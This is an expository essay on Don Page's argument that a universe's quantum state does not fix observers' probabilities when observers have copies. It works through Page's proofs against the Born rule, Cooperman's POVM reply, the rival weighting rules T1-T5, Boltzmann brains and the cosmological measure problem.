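# Don Page's argument that the quantum state does not fix what observers should expect

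## What Page claims, and the quantum theory it rests on

Don N. Page, a quantum cosmologist at the University of Alberta, applies quantum theory to the universe as a whole. The theory describes a system by a mathematical object called the quantum state, and physicists usually assume that this state determines the probability of every result an observer might get. In *Insufficiency of the quantum state for deducing observational probabilities* (2009) and related papers, Page argued that this assumption may hold when there is only one observer but fails when the universe is large enough to contain many copies of that observer. Someone who knew the complete quantum state of such a universe would still need another rule to work out what an observer should expect to see, and several different rules are consistent with the same state.

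Page (2022), in *Possibilities for probabilities*, describes two observers who are copies of each other, with identical internal states but different locations. Each measures the vertical spin of an electron, and one gets up while the other gets down. If an observer knows all this about the universe but not which copy she is, most people would say the probability that she will see up is one half. Page asks only for a probability between 0 and 1. Even that is hard to get from the quantum state in the usual way, because she is uncertain only about her location, and the state makes it certain that up occurs in one place and down in the other.

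### The Born rule in a single laboratory

A quantum state assigns every measurable quantity of a system an expectation value, which is roughly the average result over many repetitions of the measurement. States can also be added together to form a superposition. Aguirre and Tegmark (2012), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, write the state of a single electron as the superposition α|down⟩ + β|up⟩. Its components are |down⟩ and |up⟩, and their amplitudes are the numbers α and β, which must satisfy |α|² + |β|² = 1. For example, α could be 0.6 and β could be 0.8.

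A projection operator represents a yes-or-no question about the system, such as "is the spin up?" It keeps the part of a state for which the answer is yes and removes the rest. Its expectation value is the squared size of the part it keeps, so it lies between 0 and 1. For the electron above, the expectation value is 0.8² = 0.64 for the "up" operator and 0.6² = 0.36 for the "down" operator.

Max Born proposed that the wavefunction gives probabilities, and later physicists made the proposal more exact. In the form Page uses, the Born rule states that the probabilities of the possible results are the expectation values of a complete set of mutually orthogonal projection operators. Two projection operators are orthogonal if applying one after the other gives zero, as it does for up and down, because no part of the electron's state is both. A set is complete if its operators add up to the identity,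 the operator that leaves every state unchanged. The identity has expectation value 1 in any state, so the electron's two probabilities, 0.64 and 0.36 in this example, would sum to 1 whatever its amplitudes were.

### What a second copy changes

If there is also an identical laboratory far away, and the two locations are called A and B, then "up at A" and "down at A" are still orthogonal, but "up at A" and "down at B" are not, because both can be true at once. An observer who knew that she was at A could use the pair of operators for A and apply the Born rule as before. But Page (2010) argues in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe* that a copy who does not know her location has no definite projection operators to apply.

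She might leave out the location and ask whether up occurs in at least one of the laboratories. This yes-or-no question has its own projection operator. But for the two electrons, the expectation values for "up occurs in at least one of the laboratories" and "down occurs in at least one of the laboratories" are both 1, so they add up to 2.

The same thing happens when the results are a matter of chance. Page (2008), in *Typicality Derived*, imagines an observer who tosses two fair coins and records the number of heads. With one observer, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 1. With two copies, each tossing two coins, the probabilities that each record exists somewhere are:

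- 0 heads: 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16
- 1 head: 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4
- 2 heads: 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16

These sum to 13/8. The extra 5/8 is the probability that the two copies get different numbers of heads, because in those cases two of the three records exist and both count.

Page considers two ways to recover a sum of 1. One is to list the nine ordered pairs of results, such as "0 heads at A, 2 heads at B". These are mutually exclusive, but only somebody with access to both laboratories could tell which pair had occurred. The other is to ask whether a record of 1 head exists anywhere, and to add the probabilities of yes (3/4) and no (1/4). But no copy could ever confirm a no, because a copy who tosses two heads learns nothing about whether her distant double tossed one.

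### First-person and third-person probability

The figures 7/16, 3/4 and 7/16 are correct as answers to a question about what the universe contains, but the observer's question is a different one. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, distinguish between third-person and first-person probabilities. Third-person probabilities concern features of the universe, such as that it is homogeneous, that it will end in a big crunch, or that it contains a certain number of instances of our data. First-person probabilities concern what we will observe, where "we" means one particular instance among however many there are. The two kinds agree if our data occur only once.

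Page (2009), in *The Born Rule Dies*, makes the same distinction using two terms from Max Tegmark. A "bird" is a hypothetical superobserver who sees the whole universe, and a "frog" is an observer inside it who sees only her own surroundings. Page argues that the Born rule works for birds but fails for frogs who have exact copies, and so jokes that "traditional quantum mechanics is for the birds". If two frogs can tell that their surroundings differ, they are no longer copies, and the problem does not arise for them.

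Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, argues that first-person probabilities should sum to 1 because of how we test theories. We favour a theory if it gave a high probability to what we observed. If a theory could assign probability 1 to everything that exists somewhere, a theory on which every possible observation exists would pass perfectly, whatever we saw. Page thinks this would make passing too easy, so he proposes that each theory get one unit of probability to divide among all the possible observations. An example from Page's *Typicality Derived* shows why this matters. Suppose a billion separated observers each toss twenty fair coins. The chance that a given observer gets twenty tails is less than one in a million, while the chance that at least one of them does is only about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴¹⁵ short of 1. An observer who got twenty tails and used the second probability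 would have no reason to suspect that her coins were unfair.

### What counts as an observation

A sum can also exceed 1 simply because the listed possibilities overlap. Page therefore applies his argument only to sets of observations that are mutually exclusive for a single observer and exhaust the possibilities, and in which no observation is part of another. If three organisms have the data α, β and γ, the set may contain α, β and γ separately, or it may contain only the combined data of all three. It may not contain both α and the combination αβ, since any observer who has αβ also has α.

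His other illustration uses strings of binary digits. The set of all strings of one fixed length is acceptable, but the set of all finite strings is not, because some strings occur inside others, as 0101 does inside 01010. Strings of different lengths are acceptable if a marker shows where each one begins and ends, such as a double zero that appears nowhere in between.

Within these limits, Page allows many things to count as an observer, from the part of a small animal's brain that leads to one conscious perception to a whole scientific community, provided its members communicate with one another. He prefers to treat observations as conscious perceptions, each consisting of everything an organism is aware of at once. His argument does not depend on this preference, so readers who doubt that consciousness belongs in fundamental physics can substitute data sets.

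### Why there might be copies

We have no observational evidence that observers have duplicates. Page remarks that even a snowflake, which is simpler than an observer and has perhaps 10²⁰ molecules, has at least something like e to the power of ten billion possible arrangements. That is vastly more than the number of particles in the observable universe, so an irregular snowflake is very probably unique within the part of the universe we can see.

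Aguirre and Tegmark explain how the case for copies follows from cosmic inflation, a proposed period of exponential expansion in the early universe. Inflation ends at random places, which removes inflating volume, while the expansion of the rest creates more. If H is the expansion rate and t_decay the typical time for inflation to end at a given place, the inflating volume changes with time as exp[(3H − 1/t_decay)t]. For inflation to work, the exponent has to be positive for a while, and in most models it then stays positive, so inflation never ends everywhere. This produces an infinite space with the same statistical properties throughout. If a finite region can be in only finitely many distinguishable configurations, as some ideas in quantum gravity suggest, then any experimenter together with her apparatus recurs infinitely often.

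Each step here is open to doubt. Aguirre and Tegmark themselves note that inflation does end in some models, and that it may be hard to realize in some theories. But Page's argument also works in a finite universe, if it is large enough to hold two copies of the same observer.

### The same gap in a classical universe

Page points out that the difficulty also arises in classical physics. Suppose we know the entire history of a classical universe, without superpositions or chance, in which an observer sees red and a copy of that observer elsewhere sees blue. The classical counterpart of the Born rule assigns 1 to whatever occurs and 0 to whatever does not, so both observations get 1. Those values are enough for a bird, who views the whole universe from outside. A frog, who observes from within it, wants probabilities for red and blue that sum to 1, and the complete history does not determine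 them without an added rule for counting.

The obvious rule is to divide the number of times an observation occurs by the total number of observations. Page mentions that one might use duration instead. If the red observation lasts three hours and the blue one lasts an hour, counting occurrences gives red a probability of 1/2 and counting time gives it 3/4, even though the events are the same in both cases.

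Srednicki and Hartle, from their side of the debate, agree that the extra ingredient is not "especially quantum" and that a fully deterministic classical theory with known initial data would need it just as much. The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, had earlier looked for what his subtitle calls "cosmology's missing link to observation", starting only from the size of the world.

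The problem is less quantum than the titles of Page's papers suggest. A counting rule is needed because there are copies of the observer, and quantum theory only makes that need harder to notice. Page suggests that in a classical theory, hardly anyone would mistake a row of 0s and 1s for an observer's probabilities. Quantum expectation values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so they look like probabilities, and with a single observer they are the right ones. It is easy to keep using them after copies have changed the question. One result is specific to quantum theory: when there are copies, no choice of projection operators gives the observer's probabilities.

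### Three claims

It helps to keep apart three things that Page asserts, often in the same paragraph:

(a) When there are copies, the Born rule in its projection form does not give correct first-person probabilities.

(b) The quantum state does not determine which rule should replace it.

Finding that rule is the measure problem of cosmology, the problem of how to assign probabilities to observations in a universe so large that almost every possible observation occurs somewhere.

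The failure of the Born rule follows mathematically from some assumptions about what correct first-person probabilities would look like. It does not contradict the rule's record in laboratories, which Page accepts. Not everyone accepts these assumptions. In an abstract for the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Uncertainty in the Cosmological Multiverse Workshop* (2021), Marie Gueguen treats Page's conclusion as a reductio of the commitments that lead to it, and holds that more plausible ones let an experimenter keep using the Born rule without worrying about infinite space.

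The failure of projection operators does not by itself show that the state leaves the replacement open, because some further argument might single out one rule, and then knowing the state would be enough. Page's case for (b) is that he can write down several rules that give different probabilities for the same state. *Born Again* (Page 2009) accordingly lists the quantum state and the probability rules separately among the things a complete theory of the universe must contain, along with others such as the dynamical laws and a specification of what has probabilities. Srednicki and Hartle agree that the state is insufficient, but they object to saying that the Born rule has failed, because third-person probabilities still come from it.

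The last claim is partly about what the term "measure problem" covers. Cosmologists have mostly used it for the problem that in an infinite universe, the numbers of observations are infinite and their ratios are undefined. Page argues that the ambiguity already arises in a large but finite universe. Srednicki and Hartle keep the older usage, so for them, solving the measure problem would still leave first-person probabilities undetermined. One could accept (a) and (b) in full and still prefer their usage.

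### The papers

Page came to these views through a dispute with Hartle and Srednicki, physicists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had argued in 2007 that we have no right to assume that we are typical observers. Page replied in *Typicality Derived*, dated June 2008, with one new version of quantum theory meant to give probabilities that sum to 1. In August 2008 he posted *Insufficiency of the quantum state for deducing observational probabilities* (published in *Physics Letters B* in July 2009), which made the more general claim that the quantum state does not determine the rule for calculating probabilities. In the acknowledgments of *The Born Rule Dies*, he credits a long email debate with Hartle and Srednicki for convincing him of this.

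*The Born Rule Dies* is dated March 2009 and appeared in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* as "The Born Rule Fails in Cosmology". It contains a proof that the rule fails and the longest list of alternatives. *Born Again*, from July 2009, gives a shorter proof. *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, from March 2010, gives one that Page describes as simpler still and based on much weaker assumptions. He posted the preprint of *Possibilities for Probabilities* in November 2017, and the journal version came out in October 2022. By then he was mainly concerned with what might replace the Born rule and why ordinary experiments would not have shown the difference.

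## The proof that no projection operators give the right probabilities

The operators for "O1 occurs somewhere" and "O2 occurs somewhere" fail because their expectation values can sum to more than 1. The argument in *Insufficiency of the quantum state for deducing observational probabilities* went about this far, leaving open whether another pair of projection operators would work. In *The Born Rule Dies*, Page proved that none does, using a model universe small enough to check every candidate. He credits the physicist Donald Marolf with suggesting a proof.

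### Two regions and four states

The model has two regions, A and B. Each contains one observer, who gets either O1 or O2. There are four basic states: |11⟩, |12⟩, |21⟩ and |22⟩, where the first digit gives the result at A and the second the result at B. The universe can be in any superposition of these, with amplitudes b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁ and b₂₂ whose squared magnitudes sum to 1. As before, neither observer knows which region she is in.

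Page makes four assumptions:

- **Normalisation.** The probabilities of O1 and O2 sum to 1.
- **No Extra Vision Principle.** An observation that has zero amplitude everywhere in the quantum state has probability zero.
- **Probability Symmetry Principle.** If the state contains definite and equal numbers of two observations, the two are equally probable.
- **Fixed operators.** The same projection operators must work for every state, so nobody may choose them after learning what the state is.

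The first three assumptions fix the probabilities that the operators have to reproduce. In |11⟩, O2 occurs nowhere, so O1 has probability 1 and O2 has probability 0. In |22⟩, these probabilities are reversed. In any superposition b₁₂|12⟩ + b₂₁|21⟩, each observation occurs exactly once, so each has probability 1/2. The amplitudes make no difference, because they affect only which region has which result.

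Now suppose that P₁ and P₂ are orthogonal projection operators that sum to the identity and give these probabilities. The expectation value of P₁ has to be 1 for |11⟩, so P₁ keeps all of |11⟩. It has to be 0 for |22⟩, so P₁ removes |22⟩ completely. Hence

P₁ = |11⟩⟨11| + P₁′,

where |11⟩⟨11| is the projection operator onto |11⟩, and P₁′ is another projection operator that acts only on superpositions of |12⟩ and |21⟩.

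In each of these superpositions, O1 and O2 both occur exactly once, so the symmetry principle requires probability 1/2 for both. The superpositions form a two-dimensional space, which leaves three options for P₁′, and all of them fail. It could project onto the whole space, which would give O1 probability 1 in every superposition, or it could be zero, which would give O1 probability 0. Or it could project onto a single state |χ⟩ = cos θ|12⟩ + e^{iφ} sin θ|21⟩, but then O1 would have probability 1 and O2 probability 0 when the universe is in that state.

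For example, setting θ = 0 turns P₁ into the operator for "O1 occurs at A". With b₁₂ = 0.6 and b₂₁ = 0.8, this operator gives O1 a probability of 0.36. It gives 1/2 only when the two amplitudes have the same size.

A quicker argument is that the only operator with expectation value 1/2 in all these superpositions is half the identity, which is not a projection operator. Applying half the identity twice multiplies the state by 1/4, whereas applying a projection operator twice has the same effect as applying it once.

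### A shorter proof with a gap

In *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, Page replaced the symmetry principle with a weaker assumption. Let p_A be the probability of O1 for an observer who knows she is at A, and p_B the probability for one who knows she is at B. Page assumed that an observer who does not know where she is should use a weighted mean of p_A and p_B, with both weights positive. The weights need not be equal and could be, for example, 0.99 and 0.01.

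In the state b₁₂|12⟩ + b₂₁|21⟩, p_A is |b₁₂|² and p_B is |b₂₁|², so they sum to 1. Page takes P₁ and P₂ to be projections onto two orthogonal states of this form, |ψ₁⟩ and |ψ₂⟩. If the universe is in |ψ₁⟩, P₁ has expectation value 1. A weighted mean of p_A and p_B with positive weights can equal 1 only if both are 1, which is impossible when they sum to 1. So the operators give the wrong probabilities for |ψ₁⟩, and Page notes that they also do so for a range of other states.

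However, this proof treats the superpositions of |12⟩ and |21⟩ as if they were the whole space, and Page does not mention that operators on the full four-state space have more freedom. Let P₁ be the projection onto the plane spanned by

(|12⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|21⟩ + |22⟩)/√2.

In the state b₁₂|12⟩ + b₂₁|21⟩, the expectation value of P₁ is |b₁₂|²/2 + |b₂₁|²/2, which is 1/2 whatever the amplitudes are. The expectation value of P₂, the identity minus P₁, is also 1/2. So one fixed pair of projection operators gives an acceptable answer for every state that the short proof considers.

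This pair fails only on the other states. In |11⟩ both observers get O1, so p_A, p_B and any weighted mean of them equal 1, but P₁ gives 1/2. It also gives 1/2 for |22⟩, where the answer should be 0.

The proof is easy to repair. Applying the weighted-mean assumption to |11⟩ and |22⟩ first shows that P₁ must keep |11⟩ and remove |22⟩, as in the longer proof. The rest of P₁ then acts only on superpositions of |12⟩ and |21⟩, and Page's argument works. His weaker assumption is therefore enough to prove his conclusion.

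The gap matters more in *Born Again*, where Page lists only two principles, the symmetry principle and the one about fixed operators (which he calls the Prior Rule Principle). The pair of operators above satisfies both, so the proof there still needs the No Extra Vision Principle. When Page restated the short proof in 2014, he still considered only superpositions of |12⟩ and |21⟩.

### Can we reject one of the premises?

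Someone who wants to keep projection operators could choose them after learning the state. In Page's example, the state is known to be |ψ⟩ = b₁₂|12⟩ + b₂₁|21⟩. He takes a state |ψ′⟩ of the same form that is orthogonal to |ψ⟩, and lets P₁′ be the projection onto (|ψ⟩ + |ψ′⟩)/√2. The probabilities are then 1/2 each. Page objects that the same method could produce any probabilities we like from any state.

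The premise that a rule must work for more than one quantum state is less obvious in cosmology than in a laboratory, because the universe has only one state, while the same laboratory apparatus measures many. But I doubt that this helps much. If we choose the operators to produce 1/2, we must already have known that 1/2 was the right answer, and we did not get that from the state.

We could also prefer one location, applying the ordinary Born rule at A and ignoring B. This would amount to being certain that we are the copy at A. Even if the laws of physics treat all locations alike, we could pick the observation with the smallest root-mean-square distance from all the others. Preferring one location is consistent, and the 2010 proof does not exclude it, because it assumes that both weights are positive. Page calls such choices ad hoc and thinks nature is unlikely to work this way, though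 he says one might want to consider the idea further before rejecting it completely.

Page also considers giving up the symmetry principle, which he thinks would be "highly unnatural". If O1 and O2 occur equally often, they differ only in content and location, and he sees no reason why location should favour one of them. A superobserver might notice that two occurrences of O1 are neighbours while no two occurrences of O2 are, but the observers themselves don't have this information.

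This is an argument from indifference, which quantum theory does not require. Srednicki and Hartle, for instance, allow unequal weights, but the 2010 proof works for those too. One can avoid its conclusion only by giving a location zero weight or by not using weighted means.

The No Extra Vision Principle is harder to dispute. Page remarks that it allows even religious visions, since a vision would still correspond to something in the observer's own part of the quantum state.

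### Gleason's theorem

Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that the Born rule is essentially the only way to assign probabilities to projection operators, which may seem to settle the matter. More exactly, suppose a system's state space has at least three dimensions, and we give every projection operator a probability so that the probabilities sum to 1 for each complete orthogonal set. Then these probabilities must be the expectation values of the operators in some quantum state (possibly mixed).

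Page replies that Gleason's theorem need not apply, because it starts from outcomes that correspond to projection operators. "O1 occurs at A" corresponds to one, but "I observe O1" does not when the observer could be at either A or B. The theorem gives the probabilities once we have the operators, but Page asks which operator, if any, represents what the observer observes.

### Cooperman's reply

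Cooperman (2018), in *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology*, a reply that first circulated in 2010, accepts the longer proof and both of its named principles but objects to Page's definition of the Born rule. Textbooks on quantum information now allow measurements to be described by any positive operator valued measure (POVM), not just by projection operators. A POVM is a set of operators that sum to the identity and never have negative expectation values. The probability of each outcome is still an expectation value, but the operators need not be orthogonal, and applying one twice need not be the same as applying it once.

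With this wider definition, the two-region problem has a simple solution, which the physicist Bill Wootters suggested to Cooperman:

Q₁ = |11⟩⟨11| + ½(|12⟩⟨12| + |21⟩⟨21|)

Q₂ = |22⟩⟨22| + ½(|12⟩⟨12| + |21⟩⟨21|)

These operators sum to the identity. In |11⟩ they give probabilities 1 and 0, in |22⟩ they give 0 and 1, and in every superposition of |12⟩ and |21⟩ they give 1/2 and 1/2. For a general state, the probability of O1 is |b₁₁|² + ½(|b₁₂|² + |b₂₁|²). One can choose the operators without knowing the state.

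Theorists developed POVMs in the decades after the Second World War for reasons unrelated to cosmology, and experimenters now use them routinely. They provide the best way to distinguish two quantum states that are not orthogonal, and they can also give partial information about two complementary quantities at once. Cooperman also cites Gleason's theorem to support the view that POVMs are the most general measurements compatible with the usual interpretation of probability.

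Cooperman admits that his argument may look like "proverbial hair splitting" about what to include in standard quantum theory. He thinks the choice matters because Page's definition would require us to modify our most successful scientific theory, and his own would not. This seems right to me as far as the name is concerned. If physicists already use "Born rule" for POVMs, it is misleading to say the rule fails because projection operators do. Page has no objection to operators like Q₁. In 2014 he wrote that the right operators could be weighted sums of projection operators at different locations, and Q₁ is such a sum, made of half the operator for "O1 at A" plus half the operator for "O1 at B".

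Cooperman also argues that the difficulty is not special to cosmology. Suppose we treat the two copies like identical particles and allow only states that stay the same when the copies are swapped. Three basic states remain: |11⟩, |22⟩ and (|12⟩ + |21⟩)/√2. A projection operator that keeps the first and removes the second must either keep or remove the third, so it gives the third a probability of 1 or 0, never 1/2.

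He claims that projection operators fail here even without the symmetry principle, but at the crucial step he mistakenly omits w = 0 as a solution of w² = w. If we allow 0, suitable orthogonal projection operators do exist, and only the demand for 1/2 excludes them. His broader point still holds, because two identical particles in one laboratory raise the same difficulty if we ask for the spin of "one of them" without saying which.

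### Superpositions of different numbers of copies

Page's full model also allows superpositions of universes with different numbers of regions, such as |1⟩ + |11⟩. Cooperman writes down a POVM for these states too, averaging over the copies within each size of universe, but he doubts that the states make sense. Standard quantum theory gives different systems different state spaces. If one copy has l independent states, two copies have l² and three have l³. Cooperman finds no formal obstacle to joining these spaces into a single larger one, but he objects that a superposition of one system with two, as in |1⟩ + |11⟩, has no clear physical meaning.

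If Cooperman is right, much of the disagreement between Page's candidate rules disappears, because several of them differ in how they weight universes of different sizes. But his objection is not very convincing as it stands, because quantum field theory joins state spaces in this way to describe light, which can be in a superposition of different numbers of photons. Cooperman would need to explain why copies of a laboratory are different.

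### What the POVM does not settle

Cooperman says he has not shown that his POVM is the only one that meets Page's requirements, but for two occupied regions it is. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be any POVM that satisfies both principles. In |11⟩, Q₂ has expectation value 0, and a positive operator with expectation value 0 in a state maps that state to zero. So Q₁, which is the identity minus Q₂, leaves |11⟩ unchanged. By the same reasoning, Q₁ maps |22⟩ to zero. In every superposition of |12⟩ and |21⟩, Q₁ has expectation value 1/2, so it must be half the identity on the space they span, and it therefore equals Cooperman's Q₁.

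That argument depends on the symmetry principle. Without it, we could take w times the operator for "O1 at A" plus (1 − w) times the operator for "O1 at B". This gives a valid POVM for any w from 0 to 1, and measurement theory provides no reason to choose one value over another. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) concludes that the probabilities from this weighted sum are not "of fully quantum origin", because the sum is not a projection operator. Cooperman could fairly answer that POVMs are as quantum as projection operators, but something must still determine the value of w.

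With three regions, the two principles together are not enough to fix the probabilities. In |112⟩, for example, two observers get O1 and one gets O2. The No Extra Vision Principle does not apply because both observations occur, and the symmetry principle does not apply because they occur in unequal numbers.

We can write down the alternatives explicitly. Let Π₁, Π₂ and Π₃ be the projection operators onto states in which exactly one, two or three of the regions contain O1. Then define

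Q₁ = Π₃ + qΠ₂ + (1 − q)Π₁

and let Q₂ be the identity minus Q₁. For every q from 0 to 1, this is a POVM that does not depend on the state and satisfies both of Page's principles. It also treats the three regions alike, and it treats O1 and O2 alike. In |112⟩ it gives O1 the probability q. Cooperman's POVM corresponds to q = 2/3, the fraction of observers who get O1. Setting q = 1/2 would instead give equal probability to each kind of observation that occurs, however often it occurs. Neither the state nor the theory of measurement tells us which to use.

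To get 2/3 we need a further principle, such as Page's Probability Fraction Principle, which sets an observation's probability equal to its share of all observations when that share is definite. The principle is plausible, but it is an addition to the quantum state. Cooperman anticipates this situation, writing that if more than one POVM turned out to be suitable, we would presumably look for some physical principle to choose between them.

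Restricting ourselves to POVMs excludes some of Page's candidate rules. Those rules divide by a total that depends on the state, so their operators do not form a POVM, and Cooperman agrees that such rules modify the Born rule. But the example with q shows that many possibilities remain, even in a universe of fixed size with an observer in every region.

Cooperman therefore has a good answer to Page's claim that the Born rule fails, if we count POVMs as part of the rule. But he has not answered the claim that the quantum state leaves the choice of rule open, and he says that the measure problem "remains outstanding".

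## One quantum state, several sets of probabilities

Page's rules produce different sets of probabilities from the same quantum state. *Insufficiency of the quantum state for deducing observational probabilities* gives four of these rules, and *The Born Rule Dies* gives nine.

In these examples the universe is a superposition of components, which may differ in size. A component's weight |a|² is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and N is its number of regions. The observation O_j occurs in N_j of these regions. N_O is the number of regions that contain any observation at all, and the rest are empty. Each rule first gives every observation a relative probability p_j, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. Page labels the first five rules T1 to T5:

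- T1 gives equal probability to everything that occurs: p_j is 1 if O_j occurs in any component with nonzero weight, and 0 otherwise.
- T2 uses the probability that an observation occurs at least once: p_j is the sum of |a|² over the components that contain O_j.
- T3, volume weighting, uses the expected number of occurrences: p_j = Σ|a|²N_j.
- T4, volume averaging, uses the expected fraction of all regions: p_j = Σ|a|²N_j/N.
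- T5, observational averaging, uses the expected fraction of all observations: p_j = Σ|a|²N_j/N_O.

The sums run over the components. T3, T4 and T5 obey the Probability Fraction Principle, but T1 and T2 do not, because in the state |112⟩ they both give O1 a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

The principle applies only if an observation's share of all observations is the same in every component. If it differs, we have to average the shares, and T3, T4 and T5 weight the components differently. A component's weight is proportional to |a|²N_O under T3, |a|²N_O/N under T4, and |a|² under T5. Volume weighting (T3) therefore favours components with many observers, and volume averaging (T4) favours components where observers are densely packed. Under observational averaging (T5), the number of observers in a component doesn't affect its weight, as long as there is at least one.

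### A small example

Suppose component A has weight 0.8 and 10 regions, two with O1 and one with O2. Component B has weight 0.2 and 1,000 regions, 20 with O2 and none with O1.

| Rule | Relative probability of O1 | Relative probability of O2 | Probability of O1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 |
| T3 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 | 1.6/6.4 = 0.25 |
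| T4 | 0.8 × 2/10 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 1/10 + 0.2 × 20/1,000 = 0.084 | 0.16/0.244 = 0.66 |
| T5 | 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533 | 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 20/20 = 0.467 | 0.533/1 = 0.53 |

Component B has most of the expected observations, so O2 is more likely under T3. But only 2% of B's regions contain an observer, compared with 30% of A's, so T4 gives B very little weight.

Choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics may not settle which rule to use. If the state collapses to a single component, with probability |a|², and we are then equally likely to be any observer in it, the result is T5. Page had once assumed that T3 was the rule for the many-worlds interpretation, in which no collapse occurs, and that observations could therefore distinguish the two interpretations. By 2009 he still found T3 more natural than T5 for many worlds, but he no longer thought it was the only possibility.

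### Boltzmann brains

Page's larger example involves Boltzmann brains, which are observers produced by random fluctuations instead of ordinary evolution. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) explains how they could arise. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, space eventually becomes empty, but the acceleration gives it a tiny temperature. Given enough time, fluctuations at this temperature would produce almost anything, including a brain with false memories of a whole life. Such a brain would probably vanish very quickly, but more would keep appearing as space grew, until they vastly outnumbered ordinary observers.

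Page superposes two components of equal weight. One is today's observable universe, divided into 10⁸⁴ regions the size of a human brain. About 10¹⁰ of them contain a human observation, O1, and none contains a Boltzmann brain. The other is what this part of the universe may become at 10⁵⁶ times its present age, when it would have about 10^(10⁵⁶) such regions. Page assumes that no humans remain by then. He takes the probability of a Boltzmann brain in each region to be 10^(−10⁴²), which gives 10^(10⁵⁶ − 10⁴²) Boltzmann-brain observations, O2.

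Volume weighting then gives human observations a probability of about 10^−(10⁵⁶ − 10⁴² − 10), which is effectively zero. Volume averaging makes them almost certain, because humans occupy one region in 10⁷⁴ today, while Boltzmann brains occupy only one in 10^(10⁴²) in the far future. Observational averaging, T1 and T2 each give a probability of one half.

Page describes these inputs as very crude. There are only two kinds of observation and two components, and the components are really an earlier and a later stage of the same universe. The results for T3 and T4 would hardly change if we altered the number of humans or the weights of the components by a factor of a billion. The one half from T5, however, is the weight Page gave to the first component, so a weight of 0.9 would have given an answer of 0.9.

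A more serious uncertainty is whether Boltzmann brains would form at all. In *Agnesi Weighting for the Measure Problem of Cosmology* (2010), Page reports that the physicist Edward Witten does not believe they form in a vacuum, because information processing and dissipation do not occur there. Page was not convinced, because the quantum expectation value for finding a brain in a given region should be positive even in empty space.

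### Choosing a rule by its predictions

Page (2009), in *Do Our Observations Depend upon the Quantum State of the Universe?*, explains how to test a quantum state and a probability rule together, using Bayes' theorem:

P(T|O) = P(T)P(O|T) / Σ P(T′)P(O|T′),

where the sum runs over all the theories T′ under consideration. P(T) is the prior probability of theory T, which Page would make higher for simpler theories. P(O|T) is the likelihood, the probability that the theory gives to what we actually observed.

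In Page's example the likelihoods favour T4 over T3 by a factor of roughly 10^(10⁵⁶). T3 is slightly simpler, so it might deserve a higher prior, but even if its prior were a million times higher than T4's, T4 would still end up far more probable.

This argument does not depend on knowing whether we are Boltzmann brains. Page argues that nearly all Boltzmann brains would have much more disordered observations than ours. A theory in which they dominate therefore gives most of its probability to disordered observations, and very little to an ordered one like ours. He compares this to the ultraviolet catastrophe, the classical prediction that a hot body should radiate infinite power, which physicists took as a sign that something was wrong with the theory.

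Another objection is that such theories undermine the reasoning that led to them. If a theory implies that most observers have false memories and incoherent thoughts, we have little reason to trust our own evidence for it. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) discusses this objection and points out that it does not depend on inflation or a multiverse. The standard model of cosmology already describes a universe that expands forever.

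Page's case against T5 is weaker, because in his example its likelihood is only half that of T4. He suspects that T5 would do much worse in a realistic quantum state with many kinds of universe. Most of them would presumably be hostile to life, and their few observers would be very different from us. T5 would give these universes their full weight however few observers they had, while T4 would give more weight to universes where observers are common. But nobody knows what the realistic quantum state is, so this is a conjecture.

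Volume averaging is thus an empirical hypothesis in Page's approach. We cannot deduce it from the quantum state, but it affects what we should expect to see, so evidence can count for or against it. But we can only test a rule together with assumptions about the state and the dynamics. If the universe ended before many Boltzmann brains could form, volume weighting might fit our observations too. Page says he could keep T3 if someone found a simpler way to deal with Boltzmann brains. The argument also assumes that large numbers of Boltzmann brains make it likely that we are among them, an assumption that Srednicki and Hartle reject.

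### Infinite and finite versions of the measure problem

The measure problem usually concerns a universe with infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. We could list one ordinary observer for every Boltzmann brain, or one for every ten, without ever running out of either.

The usual remedy is to count observations up to some cutoff and then move the cutoff to ever later times. The ratio may approach a definite value, but that value can depend on the kind of cutoff. In the scale-factor measure, one widely discussed choice, the cutoff comes when space has expanded by a given amount.

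The problem remains unsolved, as Janssen wrote in 2026. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) states that it "has not been fully solved", although most approaches lead to similar conclusions. That paper weights regions by the volume that can support observers like us, so the kind of counting Page wants to replace is still in use.

Page (2011), in *Consciousness and the Quantum*, considers the ambiguity particularly severe in infinite universes. But the example above has only 1,010 regions, so it needs no cutoff, and the rules still give answers from 0.25 to 0.66. Even if cosmologists agreed on a cutoff, they would still need to decide how to combine components with different numbers of observers.

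Some advocates of inflation have argued that our observations do not depend on the quantum state at all, because inflation leads to the same statistics from any starting point. Page shows that a rule can make the probabilities completely independent of the state if the operator for each observation is a number times the identity, since the identity has the same expectation value in every state. But then the theory might as well list the probabilities and leave out the quantum state, and it would be a mystery why quantum theory explains our observations so well. This objection does not rule out the weaker claim that a wide range of states give nearly the same probabilities.

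### Page's later repairs

In *Born Again*, Page tries to make volume averaging look less arbitrary by deriving it from an indirect use of the Born rule. He uses density matrices, which can describe part of a quantum system when the rest is ignored. For each size of universe, he averages the density matrices of all the regions with equal weights. He then averages the results over the different sizes, using the weights |a|², and applies the Born rule to the final density matrix.

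This amounts to choosing a component according to its weight and then picking one of its regions at random. In the small example, the region contains O1 with probability 0.16, contains O2 with probability 0.084, and is empty with probability 0.756. Given that it contains an observation, the probability of O1 is 0.16/0.244 = 0.66, as under T4.

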